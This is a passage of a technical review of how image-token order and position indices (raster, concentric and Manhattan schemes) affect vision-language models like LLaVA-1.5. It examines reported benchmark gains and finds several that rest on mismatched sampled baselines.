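A simpler explanation is that the tokens already carry their positions when they leave the vision encoder. Cui and colleagues tested this on two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by changing position information in one part of the model at a time while leaving the pixels untouched. Mirroring the column positions inside the encoder changed 83 and 95 percent of the models' left–right answers, counting only questions they had answered correctly for both the original image and its mirror image. Mirroring the order of the columns in the language model changed only 2.3 and 2.9 percent of all left–right answers.

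In the second test each token kept its own index, so only the mask changed. The same edit applied to rows had a larger effect, changing 16.9 and 18.7 percent of up–down answers. Part of this effect is general disturbance, since reading the image column by column, which reverses nothing, changed 7.9 and 15.4 percent. Cui and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models use the row order to tell up from down. But their result shows that the mask can affect answers about vertical position when every distance stays the same.

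*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict position from individual image tokens, and found that both the tokens that show an object and the background tokens near it carry information about how the objects are arranged.

### Centre-out and spiral orders

A centre-out order starts in the middle of the image and ends at the border, so it puts the border closest to the question. In LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, the 92 tokens of the outermost ring would take the last 92 places, while the four central tokens would be 573 to 576 steps from the text. The mask would also give border tokens an advantage, because they could attend to everything inside the border. To bring the centre close to the question, the order has to run inwards, like the periphery-to-centre indices that Xing and colleagues later proposed.

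Centre-out orders usually follow a spiral, so consecutive tokens are always neighbours in the image, unlike in raster order. However, neighbours on different turns of the spiral are far apart in the sequence. Near the border of a 24 by 24 grid, a token and the one just outside it are almost 90 steps apart, whereas neighbours in raster order are at most 24 steps apart.

Researchers have hardly tested centre-out orders in vision-language models that answer questions, and the work on spirals concerns other kinds of model. *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) uses a clockwise spiral from the centre to generate images. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) includes a spiral among six fixed orders for image classifiers. Neither kind of model is given a question, so its image tokens can't be near one or far from one. The same is true in *Denoising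 Autoregressive Representation Learning* (2024), which found raster order close to the best fixed order for learning to recognize images. Scanning the image block by block did as well or slightly better, and random orders needed longer training to catch up.

The pasted-object counts give some reason to try a centre-out order. The top and bottom rows were weak under both raster and reversed order, and a centre-out order would place both close to the question. If being closer to the question helps, accuracy should rise in those rows and fall in the middle. An inward spiral with the same training would be the natural comparison.

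### Orders that depend on the image

A model can also learn an order that varies from image to image. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) presents such a model for reading documents. Its encoder processes the image tokens alongside an equal number of learned query vectors. Each query attends to all the image tokens and to the queries before it, and only the query outputs reach the language model. The first output can therefore draw on a page's title and a later one on its second column, wherever they are on the page. This is looser than a reordering, because one output can mix many patches, and a patch can contribute to several outputs or to none.

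On OmniDocBench, a benchmark of 1,355 document pages, the overall score rose from 87.36 for the previous DeepSeek-OCR to 91.09. The error in reading order, measured by how many edits separate the model's order from the correct one (0 is perfect), fell from 0.085 to 0.057. It fell for all nine document types, though only from 0.101 to 0.100 for magazines. Errors in the text itself rose for books and newspapers. These changes can't be attributed to the token order alone, because Wei and colleagues also replaced a CLIP encoder of about 300 million parameters with a 500-million-parameter language model, rebalanced part of the training data and merged some layout labels. The effect on the location gap is unknown because they don't report results by position on the page. The region closest to the question in the token order would vary by page and would presumably often be whatever a person reads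 last.

*Pts3D-LLM* (2025) also compared token orders, in language models that describe three-dimensional scenes and answer questions about them. Sorting tokens by their original patch position gave better results than random orders. Grouping tokens by object and placing these groups at the end of the sequence, after the rest of the scene, worked better still, with a gain of 3.4 percent on captioning. The gain could have come from placing the objects closest to the text, which the decay account predicts would help, or from placing each object's tokens next to one another.

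## Concentric causal attention

Reversing or shuffling the image tokens leaves them spread over 576 position indices, so some patches are always hundreds of steps from the question. After their pasted-object experiment, Xing and colleagues proposed concentric causal attention, which shortens these distances by having many tokens share an index. A LLaVA-1.5 image takes up only 12 indices, and the causal mask runs from the edge of the image to its centre.

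### Rings on a 6 by 6 grid

A grid of 36 tokens is enough to show how this works. Xing and colleagues divide the grid into square rings and number the rings from the edge inwards. Each token's position index is the number of its ring:

```
1 1 1 1 1 1
1 2 2 2 2 1
1 2 3 3 2 1
1 2 3 3 2 1
1 2 2 2 2 1
1 1 1 1 1 1
```

The outer ring has 20 tokens, the middle ring 12 and the centre 4. The first text token has index 4. On a grid with n rows and n columns, the token in row r and column c has index min(r, c, n + 1 − r, n + 1 − c), which measures how far it is from the nearest edge.

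The mask also follows the rings, so a token can attend to rings further out but not further in. Each of the 12 tokens in the middle ring can attend to all 20 tokens in the outer ring, and each of the four central tokens can attend to all 32 tokens around them. Text tokens still attend to the whole image.

In raster order, the token in the second row and second column has index 8 and can attend to seven earlier tokens, six in the top row and one to its left. The tokens to its right and below it come later, so it cannot attend to them. With the ring mask, it can attend to the border on all four sides, including the opposite corner. Its index also differs by at most 1 from those of all its neighbours, whereas in raster order the token directly below it is six steps away.

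The drawback is that an index no longer identifies a single place in the image. All four corners have index 1, and mirroring the grid or turning it by 90 degrees changes neither the indices nor the mask. The language model therefore can't use either to tell left from right or top from bottom, and has to rely on whatever position information the vision encoder has put into the tokens. This may matter little for left and right, since Cui and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-VL models relied almost entirely on the encoder for that distinction.

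### From 576 indices to 12

On the 24 by 24 grid of LLaVA-1.5 there are 12 rings. Ring k has 100 − 8k tokens, from 92 at the edge to 4 in the centre, and lies 13 − k steps from the first text token. The mean distance is

Σ (100 − 8k)(13 − k) / 576 = 4,888 / 576 ≈ 8.5

with k running from 1 to 12. In raster order the mean is 288.5. The furthest token is now 12 steps away instead of 576.

A smaller gradient remains from the centre to the edge. Outer rings have more tokens, so most of the image is at the far end of this gradient. The four outermost rings, which are at least nine steps from the text, contain 320 of the 576 tokens.

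Under RoPE, even a distance of 12 steps can lower the attention score considerably. Suppose that a query and a key match perfectly and that all 64 pairs of entries in one of Vicuna's attention heads contribute equally. The score then keeps 97 percent of its full value at 1 step, 66 percent at 12 steps and 23 percent at 576. The difference between the nearest and the furthest image token is therefore 74 percentage points in raster order and 31 with the rings. The rings make the range of distances about 50 times shorter, but more than 40 percent of the difference remains because the fast-turning pairs rotate out of alignment within a few steps. Trained queries and keys may not behave like this idealized pair, but if distance causes the location gap, concentric indices should still leave a visible gap between centre and edge.

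The mask also favors the center, because central tokens can gather information from more of the image than other tokens can. This suits photographs whose subject is in the middle. Chen and colleagues object that the method assumes everything relevant to the question is central, and that it loses detail elsewhere. The objection seems strongest for images such as screenshots and street scenes, where the answer may be a small sign in a corner. The new indices also put all of the top and bottom rows, which were weak in both pasted-object maps, farthest from the text.

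### The reported gains

Xing and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with the new indices and mask and reported improvements on most tests.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 baseline | Concentric |
|---|---|---|
| POPE on COCO photographs, mean accuracy of the three versions | 81.38 | 86.86 |
| MME, sum of existence, count, position and colour | 565.33 | 641.66 |
| CHAIR, share of captions with a hallucinated object (lower is better) | 46.2 | 43.0 |
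| VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs) | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 58.2 | 57.8 |

A 5.5-point gain on POPE is an extra 164 correct answers per 3,000 questions. But the baseline is surprisingly low, given that the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.30 in the shuffling experiment.

### A baseline from another paper

Instead of measuring the POPE and MME baselines themselves, Xing and colleagues took them from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. That paper is about a different remedy, visual contrastive decoding, which runs the model on both the original image and a noisy copy and favours answers that become less likely with the noise.

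Leng and colleagues used direct sampling for the baseline that they label "Regular". Direct sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, whereas greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Leng and colleagues' own method also sampled, so the comparison was consistent.

Sampling lowers scores on yes-or-no questions. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a picture without a cell phone showed one, and it assigned a probability of 91.2 percent to "no" and 8.8 percent to "yes". Greedy decoding always gets this question right, while sampling gets it wrong 8.8 percent of the time. Sampling also gets some questions right when the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability, but these are fewer because the model is usually right.

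LLaVA-1.5 scores higher on POPE with greedy decoding than with sampling. Over five sampled runs, Leng and colleagues got mean accuracies of 83.29, 81.88 and 78.96 on the random, popular and adversarial versions, an average of 81.38. Their supplement reports a greedy score of 87.10 for the same model on the random version, almost 4 points higher. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding on all three versions and got 87.1, 85.8 and 83.6, an average of 85.5. The concentric model's lead is 5.5 points over the sampled average but only 1.4 over this greedy average. Yin and colleagues also tested the POPE versions built on two other photograph collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, where switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's average by 4.3 and 6.0 points.

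This would matter less if the concentric model had also sampled its answers, but it probably didn't. If sampling had lowered its score by the usual 3 or 4 points, its greedy score would be around 90, but a concentric model of the same size that Chen and colleagues trained later averaged 86.55.

The MME baseline has the same defect and is also noisy. Its standard deviation over the five runs was 32.92, almost half the reported gain of 76. Across all of MME's perception subtasks, Yin and colleagues measured scores of 1,282.1 for LLaVA-1.5 with sampling and 1,475.1 with greedy decoding.

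One of Leng and colleagues' experiments shows how much of the gain is available without changing the position indices. Contrastive decoding includes a filter that discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the filter off, the scores on the four subtasks summed to 577.22. With the fraction at 0.5, so that "yes" and "no" both remain only if the model is fairly undecided, the sum was 635.00, within 7 points of the concentric score. Most of the difference between the two settings presumably comes from making sampling behave like greedy decoding.

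The four subtasks look quite different once a retrained raster model is included.

| Model, 7 billion parameters | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster, sampled (Leng and colleagues) | 175.67 | 124.67 | 114.00 | 151.00 | 565.33 |
| Concentric (Xing and colleagues) | 190.00 | 148.33 | 128.33 | 175.00 | 641.66 |
| Raster, retrained (Chen and colleagues) | 190.00 | 158.33 | 128.33 | 175.00 | 651.66 |
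| Concentric, retrained (Chen and colleagues) | 190.00 | 153.33 | 133.33 | 170.00 | 646.66 |

The two concentric models' scores differ by 5 points, and the two raster baselines' scores by 86. The research groups therefore agree on how well a concentric model does, and nearly all of their disagreement is about which baseline to compare it with. Xing and colleagues' concentric model matches the retrained raster model on three of the four subtasks and scores lower on counting.

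The copied number also appears in later work. Zhu and colleagues list 565.33 for LLaVA-1.5 next to the scores of three remedies: 638.33 for a method that recalibrates attention, 641.66 for concentric causal attention and 648.33 for their own shared position index. The retrained raster model beats all three, although they seem to be large improvements over 565.33. Readers should therefore discount gains that newer papers report over a baseline of 81.38 on POPE or 565.33 on MME.

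### Training both orders alike

Chen and colleagues ran the fairest test so far of concentric against raster order. They trained both kinds of model at three sizes, using the same data and settings. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, combines a SigLIP vision encoder with the language model Phi-2, and the two larger ones are LLaVA-1.5 models. Chen and colleagues were promoting a third method of their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour raster over concentric order.

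| Size | Order | POPE random | POPE popular | POPE adversarial | MME, four subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Raster | 88.50 | 86.93 | 85.60 | 641.66 |
| 3B | Concentric | 88.63 | 87.27 | 85.67 | 646.67 |
| 7B | Raster | 88.33 | 87.13 | 85.63 | 651.66 |
| 7B | Concentric | 87.83 | 86.40 | 85.43 | 646.66 |
| 13B | Raster | 88.77 | 87.70 | 85.90 | 675.00 |
| 13B | Concentric | 87.90 | 87.13 | 85.80 | 701.67 |

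The concentric model no longer has an advantage on POPE. At 7 billion parameters, it is behind by 0.50, 0.73 and 0.20 points, or 15, 22 and 6 answers out of 3,000. It is also slightly behind at 13 billion and slightly ahead at 3 billion. With one training run per model, these differences don't show that concentric order is worse, but an improvement of 5 points would have been easy to see.

MME has one larger difference, at 13 billion parameters, where the concentric model leads by almost 27 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from the counting score, which rises from 155 to 180. Because a single answer can be worth 5 points, the rise could come from as few as five answers. At 7 billion parameters, the counting score fell.

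### Attention after the first layer

Xing and colleagues' evidence that RoPE weakens attention to distant image tokens came from the language model's first layer. Chen and colleagues plotted attention from the text to the image in every layer of their 7-billion-parameter models, using one picture and a request to describe it in detail. In the first layer, attention to the important parts of the picture was stronger in the concentric model. But in both models, the attention pattern changed little from the third layer to the last.

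From the third layer on, attention concentrated on a few image tokens, which Chen and colleagues call anchor tokens. Earlier work had described the same pattern and linked it to hallucination. The pattern was especially strong in the concentric model, where the remaining tokens received very little attention.

If this holds for other images, it would help explain why benchmark scores barely change. The new indices change where attention goes in the first layers, but the model then returns to a pattern that has little to do with distance. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of pictures, and attention weights are an imperfect guide to which tokens affect an answer. The same picture, a parody of a famous portrait with a dog in it, is also a small counterexample to the worry about lost detail. The raster model's caption put a dining table in the background, while the concentric model's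 caption mentioned the river and mountain that are actually there.

### Hallucination in captions

The CHAIR result is more credible than the POPE and MME gains because Xing and colleagues ran the baseline themselves. They compared the two models using the same decoding method for both, first greedy decoding and then beam search, which keeps several candidate captions going at once and picks the most probable. The decoding method also affects CHAIR scores. In tests by Yin and colleagues, which used a setup with fewer hallucinations overall, sampling instead of greedy decoding raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6 to 23.2 percent.

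The concentric model lowered this share from 46.2 to 43.0 percent. Recall, the proportion of objects in the image that the caption mentions, stayed the same, so the model did not improve its score simply by mentioning fewer objects.

The 3.2-point drop is small. On 500 images, a common sample size for this test, it would be 16 captions, a difference that chance alone could produce. The comparison also uses only one trained model for each order, so variation between training runs may explain part of the drop. But nothing in the setup favours the concentric model, and a modest reduction of hallucination in long captions is the best-supported of the method's claimed benefits. The comparison would be worth repeating with several training runs for each order.

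Captions can improve while POPE scores stay flat. A POPE question needs only a one-word answer, whereas a long caption gives the model many chances to add something plausible that isn't in the image.

### General ability

Xing and colleagues also copied the baselines for the general benchmarks, but this was less of a problem. Their VizWiz baseline of 50.0 is close to the 50.34 that Chen and colleagues measured after retraining a raster model.

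The VizWiz gain is the only improvement on a general benchmark that clearly reappears when both orders get the same training. Chen and colleagues found increases of 6.8, 2.2 and 2.6 points at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The increase at 7 billion is less than a third of the 7.6 points Xing and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues describe the photographs as rather unclear, with the subject filling much of the frame, which should suit an order that favours the centre. The gain could also come from the many VizWiz questions that can't be answered from the photograph, where the correct response is to say so. A model that called more questions unanswerable would gain points without seeing any better. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this had happened.

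Concentric causal attention seems to make models slightly worse at reading text. TextVQA scores fell by 0.4 points in the original comparison and by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points at the three sizes in the retraining. Any one of these losses could be noise, but the score fell all four times, and a real loss is plausible because text often sits away from the centre of a photograph.

Chen and colleagues report 15 other scores for question answering and general ability, counting VizWiz and TextVQA, and both languages of a bilingual benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter concentric model scores higher than the baseline on eight, lower on six and the same on one. At 13 billion parameters, it scores higher on four and lower on eleven. The largest loss is on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. The concentric model loses 1.6 points there at 7 billion parameters and 3.6 at 13 billion, though it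 gains 0.6 at 3 billion. On RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding in everyday scenes, the loss is half a point or less at every size. This is mildly surprising because the method's indices can't distinguish left from right, and it fits with the idea that the encoder supplies most of this information.

The weights of Xing and colleagues' model are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The *cca* collection by xing0047 contains a checkpoint from the first training stage and the finished 7-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues later compared a concentric LLaVA-1.5, apparently this one, with the ordinary version on four benchmarks that the original paper had not used.

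| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | Concentric |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options (university-level questions with images) | 35.22 | 33.40 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 19.08 | 18.64 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 69.51 | 69.66 |
| CRPE (relations between objects) | 66.71 | 65.81 |
| HallusionBench (hallucination and visual illusions) | 48.25 | 49.21 |

The differences are all below 2 points, and neither model scores higher on every benchmark. The concentric model scores a point higher on HallusionBench, consistent with the CHAIR result, but almost a point lower on CRPE, which Zhu and colleagues also treat as a hallucination test. The ten-option scores are also so low that the difference between them is not very informative. As a check on the original claims, these results agree with those of the retraining. The concentric model is roughly as capable as the raster model, with no sign of a broad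 improvement.

### Describing the right object

The only direct comparison of the two orders on grounding uses the RefCOCO datasets. Chen and colleagues present it as a test of localization, but they score it unusually, with CIDEr, which measures how closely a text matches phrases that people wrote and gives more weight to rarer words. It therefore tests how well the model describes an object, not whether it can draw a box around it. The two skills are related, since a good phrase has to single out the right object, but a model could have one without the other.

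| Dataset and split | 7B raster | 7B concentric | Change at 7B | Change at 3B | Change at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | 34.19 | 32.23 | −1.96 | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| RefCOCO, test A | 18.07 | 16.51 | −1.56 | +0.20 | −0.75 |
| RefCOCO, test B | 46.89 | 42.49 | −4.40 | −2.07 | −1.84 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 34.30 | 32.66 | −1.64 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| RefCOCO+, test A | 21.63 | 20.00 | −1.63 | +0.66 | −0.43 |
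| RefCOCO+, test B | 43.53 | 40.41 | −3.12 | −2.06 | −0.94 |
| RefCOCOg, validation | 61.21 | 59.72 | −1.49 | +2.59 | −2.00 |
| RefCOCOg, test | 59.40 | 58.47 | −0.93 | +1.76 | +0.11 |

At 7 billion parameters, the concentric model is worse on all eight splits, by 2.1 points on average. At 13 billion it is worse on seven of the eight, by 0.9 points on average, and at 3 billion the gains and losses cancel out. This is the most consistent evidence that the concentric method hurts performance, although the eight splits share much of their material, so they aren't independent tests.

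The symmetry of the rings is probably not the main cause of the losses. Many RefCOCO phrases use words like "left", but the 7-billion-parameter model loses nearly as much on RefCOCO+, which bans location words (2.1 points on average, against 2.6). At that size, test B has the largest loss within both datasets, and the losses recur at the other two sizes. Test A consists of people and test B of other kinds of object. People may more often be the central subject of a photograph, so an order that favours the centre would hurt test B more. A breakdown of the scores by location would show whether that is the reason.

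### The experiments still missing

Xing and colleagues made pasted-object maps for the raster and reversed models but don't report one for the concentric model. They report only benchmark averages for it, which don't directly show that the method reduces the location gap.

The missing map would help explain any remaining differences in accuracy across the image. Ring indices and the ring mask treat all four sides of the image identically, so if the model still answers less accurately about objects at the top edge than at the left edge, the cause would have to be the vision encoder or the training data. Testing 3,000 objects at 144 positions would take 432,000 short questions to a model that anyone can download, plus another 432,000 about absent objects to check for a bias towards answering yes.

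The paper also has no experiment that separates the effect of the indices from that of the mask. This would require training two more models, one with ring indices and the raster mask, and the other with raster indices and the ring mask. The first has the same drawback as reversing only the indices, because tokens on the left edge would attend to earlier tokens with higher indices. The second only partly avoids this, since a token near the top would attend to border tokens at the bottom of the image, which also have higher raster indices. The experiment would need to distinguish any penalty from these unfamiliar rotations from the effect under test, perhaps by training long enough for the model to adapt.

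## Manhattan causal attention

The concentric method gives every token on the border of an image the same index, whether it lies in a corner or halfway along an edge. *MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer numbering, called Manhattan causal attention, that counts steps inwards from the four corners. Yun Xing and Yiheng Li worked on both methods.

### Counting from the corners

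Each corner token gets the coordinates (0, 0). The first coordinate grows by one with each row towards the middle of the image, and the second with each column. The position index is their sum. On a grid with n rows and n columns, where n is even, the token in row r and column c has

x = min(r − 1, n − r), y = min(c − 1, n − c), index = x + y

The indices on a 6 by 6 grid are:

```
0 1 2 2 1 0
1 2 3 3 2 1
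2 3 4 4 3 2
2 3 4 4 3 2
1 2 3 3 2 1
0 1 2 2 1 0
```

For example, the token in row 2 and column 3 has coordinates (1, 2) and index 3. Tokens with the same index lie along diagonals instead of square rings. Near the centre, the diagonals join to form diamonds, and further out they cut across the corners of the image.

On LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, each coordinate runs from 0 to 11, so there are 23 distinct indices, from 0 to 22. The four corner tokens have index 0, the four central tokens have index 22, and 48 tokens share the middle index, 11. If the text continues the count at 23, the central tokens are 1 step from the first text token, the corners are 23 steps away, and the mean distance is 12 steps.

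The Manhattan index brings no token closer to the text than the concentric method does. A token a rows and b columns from the nearest of the four central tokens is 1 + max(a, b) steps from the text with rings and 1 + a + b with the Manhattan index. The two distances are equal in the middle two rows and columns, and the Manhattan distance is longer everywhere else. The middle of the top edge is 12 steps away under both methods, but the corners move from 12 steps to 23. The idealized query and key that kept 66 percent of their score at 12 steps keep 59 percent at 23. If distance causes the location gap, the model should be slightly less accurate at the corners than it would be with rings.

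Zhao and colleagues criticize the concentric method as a heuristic that redirects attention to the centre, but their index also places the centre closest to the text.

### Where the distance is not a Manhattan distance

The Manhattan distance between two patches is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Zhao and colleagues define it as (xⱼ − xᵢ) + (yⱼ − yᵢ), without absolute values, so a step inwards along one axis can cancel a step outwards along the other.

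The middle of the top edge, at (0, 11), and the middle of the left edge, at (11, 0), are 22 patches apart, but both have index 11, so RoPE treats them as if they were in the same place. Opposite corners are 46 patches apart and also share an index. The index distance from the text to an image token is that token's Manhattan distance to the centre, plus one. Between two image tokens, the difference in index equals the Manhattan distance only for some pairs, such as two tokens in the same quarter of the image when one is closer to the centre on both axes. Touching patches in the same row or column stay close, with indices that differ by at most 1.

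Like the ring indices, the Manhattan indices are symmetric, so they don't distinguish left from right.

The mask applies the usual causal rule to the new indices, so a token can attend to tokens with lower indices but not higher ones. On the 6 by 6 grid, the token in row 2 and column 2 can attend to 12 tokens, the three nearest each corner. It cannot attend to its neighbours on the right and below, which both have index 3. Under the ring mask, the same token could attend to all 20 border tokens. Outside the middle rows and columns, a token has only two neighbours with lower indices. Zhao and colleagues say their mask lets image tokens focus on neighbours in four directions, but this describes the image as a whole, where information flows inwards from each corner.

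### The main results

Zhao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the new indices and mask on its usual data, making one pass through 558,000 image–caption pairs and then one through 665,000 conversations. They also applied the method to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and to InternVL-7B. They used greedy decoding and limited captions to 512 tokens.

| Model | Order | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Recall |
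|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Raster | 79.8 | 79.3 | 47.0 | 13.8 | 76.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Manhattan | 86.5 | 86.0 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 76.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Raster | 82.7 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 12.7 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Manhattan | 86.1 | 85.9 | 37.2 | 10.3 | 78.0 |
| InternVL-7B | Raster | 82.2 | 81.6 | 45.8 | 12.9 | 79.1 |
| InternVL-7B | Manhattan | 83.6 | 83.1 | 44.9 | 12.3 | 80.3 |

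The claimed gains for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA are 6.7 points on both POPE measures, with reductions of 9 and 2.9 points on the two CHAIR measures. For InternVL, the gains on POPE are about 1.5 points, and both CHAIR reductions are below 1 point.

### A sampled baseline with a greedy label

Zhao and colleagues label the 7-billion-parameter baseline "Greedy Search", but its POPE scores almost certainly come from sampling. Leng and colleagues had tested LLaVA-1.5 with direct sampling on nine versions of POPE, which combine three photograph collections with three ways of choosing absent objects. The nine accuracies average 79.8 and the nine F1 scores average 79.3, the same as the baseline's. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) labels a row with the same average F1 "Sampling", and its greedy row for the same model averages 84.3. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual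 Question Answering* (2026) warns that calling Leng and colleagues' baseline greedy would change the setting.

The baseline also looks wrong when compared with the results for other decoding methods. In the same table, beam search on the unmodified model has an F1 of 84.9, 5.6 points above "greedy" search. The two methods should nearly always agree on one-word answers. *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (2024), whose first author is also a lead author of *MCA-LLaVA*, has a greedy row with identical caption scores but a POPE F1 of 85.7. Measured against that figure, the Manhattan model's gain is 0.3 points instead of 6.7.

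Greedy scores for the same model vary between papers, so the true gain is uncertain. *Pensieve* (2024) reports greedy results that average about 84.9 for accuracy and 84.4 for F1 over the nine versions. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports averages of 79.5 and 82.4. That accuracy is as low as the disputed baseline's, which shows that a greedy run can score this badly. But the run's F1 is well above its accuracy, a sign of too many yes answers. The disputed baseline's F1 is below its accuracy, as in Leng and colleagues' samples. Against these greedy runs, the Manhattan model's F1 gain ranges from 0.3 to 3.6 points.

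Part of this variation may come from how researchers extract the answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, compared two ways of reading yes or no from the same LLaVA-1.5 outputs. The first compares the scores for forms of "yes" and "no" that the model never produces at that point, because its actual answers begin with a space and a capital letter. The second includes the forms it does produce. On the adversarial version of POPE, the first method gives an F1 of 76.1 and the second 82.2. They also found published baselines for the same model and POPE version ranging from 73.5 to 82.1. A 6-point gain over another group's number is therefore weak evidence of improvement, but they could not determine which papers used which method, so these differences don't show that any particular gain is false.

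Zhao and colleagues also quote the concentric model's POPE scores. The figures they list, 86.5 for accuracy and 85.9 for F1, match the averages of Xing and colleagues' nine results. The Manhattan model equals the concentric model on accuracy and beats it by 0.1 on F1. The concentric model had no lead on POPE once Chen and colleagues gave both orders the same training, so a similar score is no reason to expect the Manhattan model to have a lead.

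### A gain of 105 points on MME

The Manhattan model scores 650.00 on the four MME subtasks, with 190.00 for existence, 163.33 for count, 126.67 for position and 170.00 for colour. Zhao and colleagues report this as a gain of 105 points over a greedy baseline of 545.00. They also list a "Beam" baseline of 565.34, which is Leng and colleagues' sampled averages relabelled. It can't be a single beam-search run, because a single run's subtask scores are multiples of 1.67 and the row's existence score of 175.67 is not.

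The greedy baseline of 545.00 is low, but it could come from a real run. Greedy runs of LLaVA-1.5 sum to about 632 in *Pensieve*, 631 in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) and 643 in *MDSAM* (2025), while *Visual Attention Drifts,but Anchors Hold* (2026) reports an even lower score of 515. Chen and colleagues' retrained raster model scores 651.66, slightly higher than the Manhattan model.

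Decoding settings alone can produce a difference as large as the claimed gain. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024), tuning the sampling temperature raises the sum of an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B's four scores from 573.3 with default settings to 686.6. That is higher than the score of any renumbered 7-billion-parameter model so far.

The Manhattan model beats the concentric model by 15 points on counting, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to finer perception of the whole image. The difference could come from as few as three answers. The concentric model scores higher on position and colour. Its scores are again the published ones.

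### Fewer hallucinations in captions

The CHAIR reductions are more credible because the baseline agrees with other measurements. Zhao and colleagues report a hallucinated object in 47.0 percent of captions from LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, close to the 46.2 percent that Xing and colleagues measured and the 48.4 percent that *MDSAM* reports. The Manhattan model's captions are also almost as long as the baseline's (92.5 against 94.2 on average), and recall is unchanged at 76.6, so the model did not improve simply by mentioning fewer things. On 500 images, a 9-point drop would be 45 captions, which is more than the choice of images would usually produce by chance.

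The comparison lacks a raster model trained alongside the Manhattan one. The baseline row had already appeared in the 2024 paper, so differences in training or evaluation between the two models could account for some of the drop. The reduction of about 7 points at 13 billion parameters is encouraging, but the method had almost no effect in InternVL, which suggests that the benefit depends on the model.

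It is less clear whether the Manhattan method reduces hallucination in captions more than the concentric one. The Manhattan model hallucinates at least one object in 38.0 percent of captions, against 43.0 percent for the concentric model, but it also mentions fewer of the objects that are present, with a recall of 76.6 against 80.4. The raster baselines in the two papers differ in recall by almost as much, so the test images or settings probably weren't the same. In an airport scene that Zhao and colleagues use as an example, the concentric model described passengers preparing to board and miscounted the bags, while the Manhattan model correctly described them waiting for their luggage.

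### General ability

Scores on general benchmarks rise across the board, though mostly by a few points or less.

| Benchmark | Raster | Concentric | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 53.7 | 53.6 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| MMBench (multiple-choice questions on many skills) | 64.3 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| MMStar (multiple-choice questions on images) | 30.0 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
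| VQAv2 | 78.5 | – | 78.9 |
| SEED-Bench (questions on images and video) | 58.6 | 61.7 | 62.1 |

The concentric scores here don't match the published ones. Xing and colleagues reported 57.6 on VizWiz, 69.8 on ScienceQA and 65.4 on MMBench. With those figures, the concentric model would beat the Manhattan model on the first two tests and trail by 0.4 on the third. Zhao and colleagues may have rerun the concentric model, since they used a common evaluation program for these benchmarks. Their VizWiz score for it, 53.7, is also much closer to the roughly 52.5 that Chen and colleagues got from a retrained concentric model.

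The table shows no sign of a loss of general ability, but some relevant results are missing. Zhao and colleagues name TextVQA among their benchmarks but give no score for it. That score would have been useful because the concentric model did slightly worse on TextVQA in every comparison, and the Manhattan index puts text in the corners of a photograph even farther away. They also report no grounding test, where the concentric model's losses were most consistent.

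### Which part of the image is closest

No experiment changes only the indices or only the mask. Zhao and colleagues did vary where the count starts, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one variant, the coordinates start at the centre and grow outwards, which puts the corners closest to the text. In another, they start from both the centre and the corners, so the tokens closest to the text lie in a diamond between the centre and the corners.

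| Count starts from | Closest to the text | Distinct indices | POPE accuracy | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners (the proposed method) | Centre | 23 | 86.5 | 38.0 |
| Centre | Corners | 23 | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Centre and corners | Diamond between them | 12 | 81.2 | 52.4 |

These results are more informative than the headline gains because they compare unusual orders with one another. Counting from the centre produces exactly the same set of distances as counting from the corners, but accuracy is 5.3 points lower and the share of captions with hallucinated objects is 12.8 points higher. The variant with only 12 indices keeps every token within 12 steps of the text and does no better. Both variants have worse caption scores than raster order (47.0).

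Shorter distances alone therefore can't explain the proposed method's results. It seems to matter that the centre comes last, perhaps because photographers tend to put their subjects there. If so, the method works by favouring the centre, which could raise a benchmark average while making accuracy less even across the image. The mask may also be responsible, since reversing the count reverses which tokens can gather information from the rest of the image. Each variant was apparently trained only once, so random variation could also explain part of the differences.

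### Even attention, unmeasured accuracy

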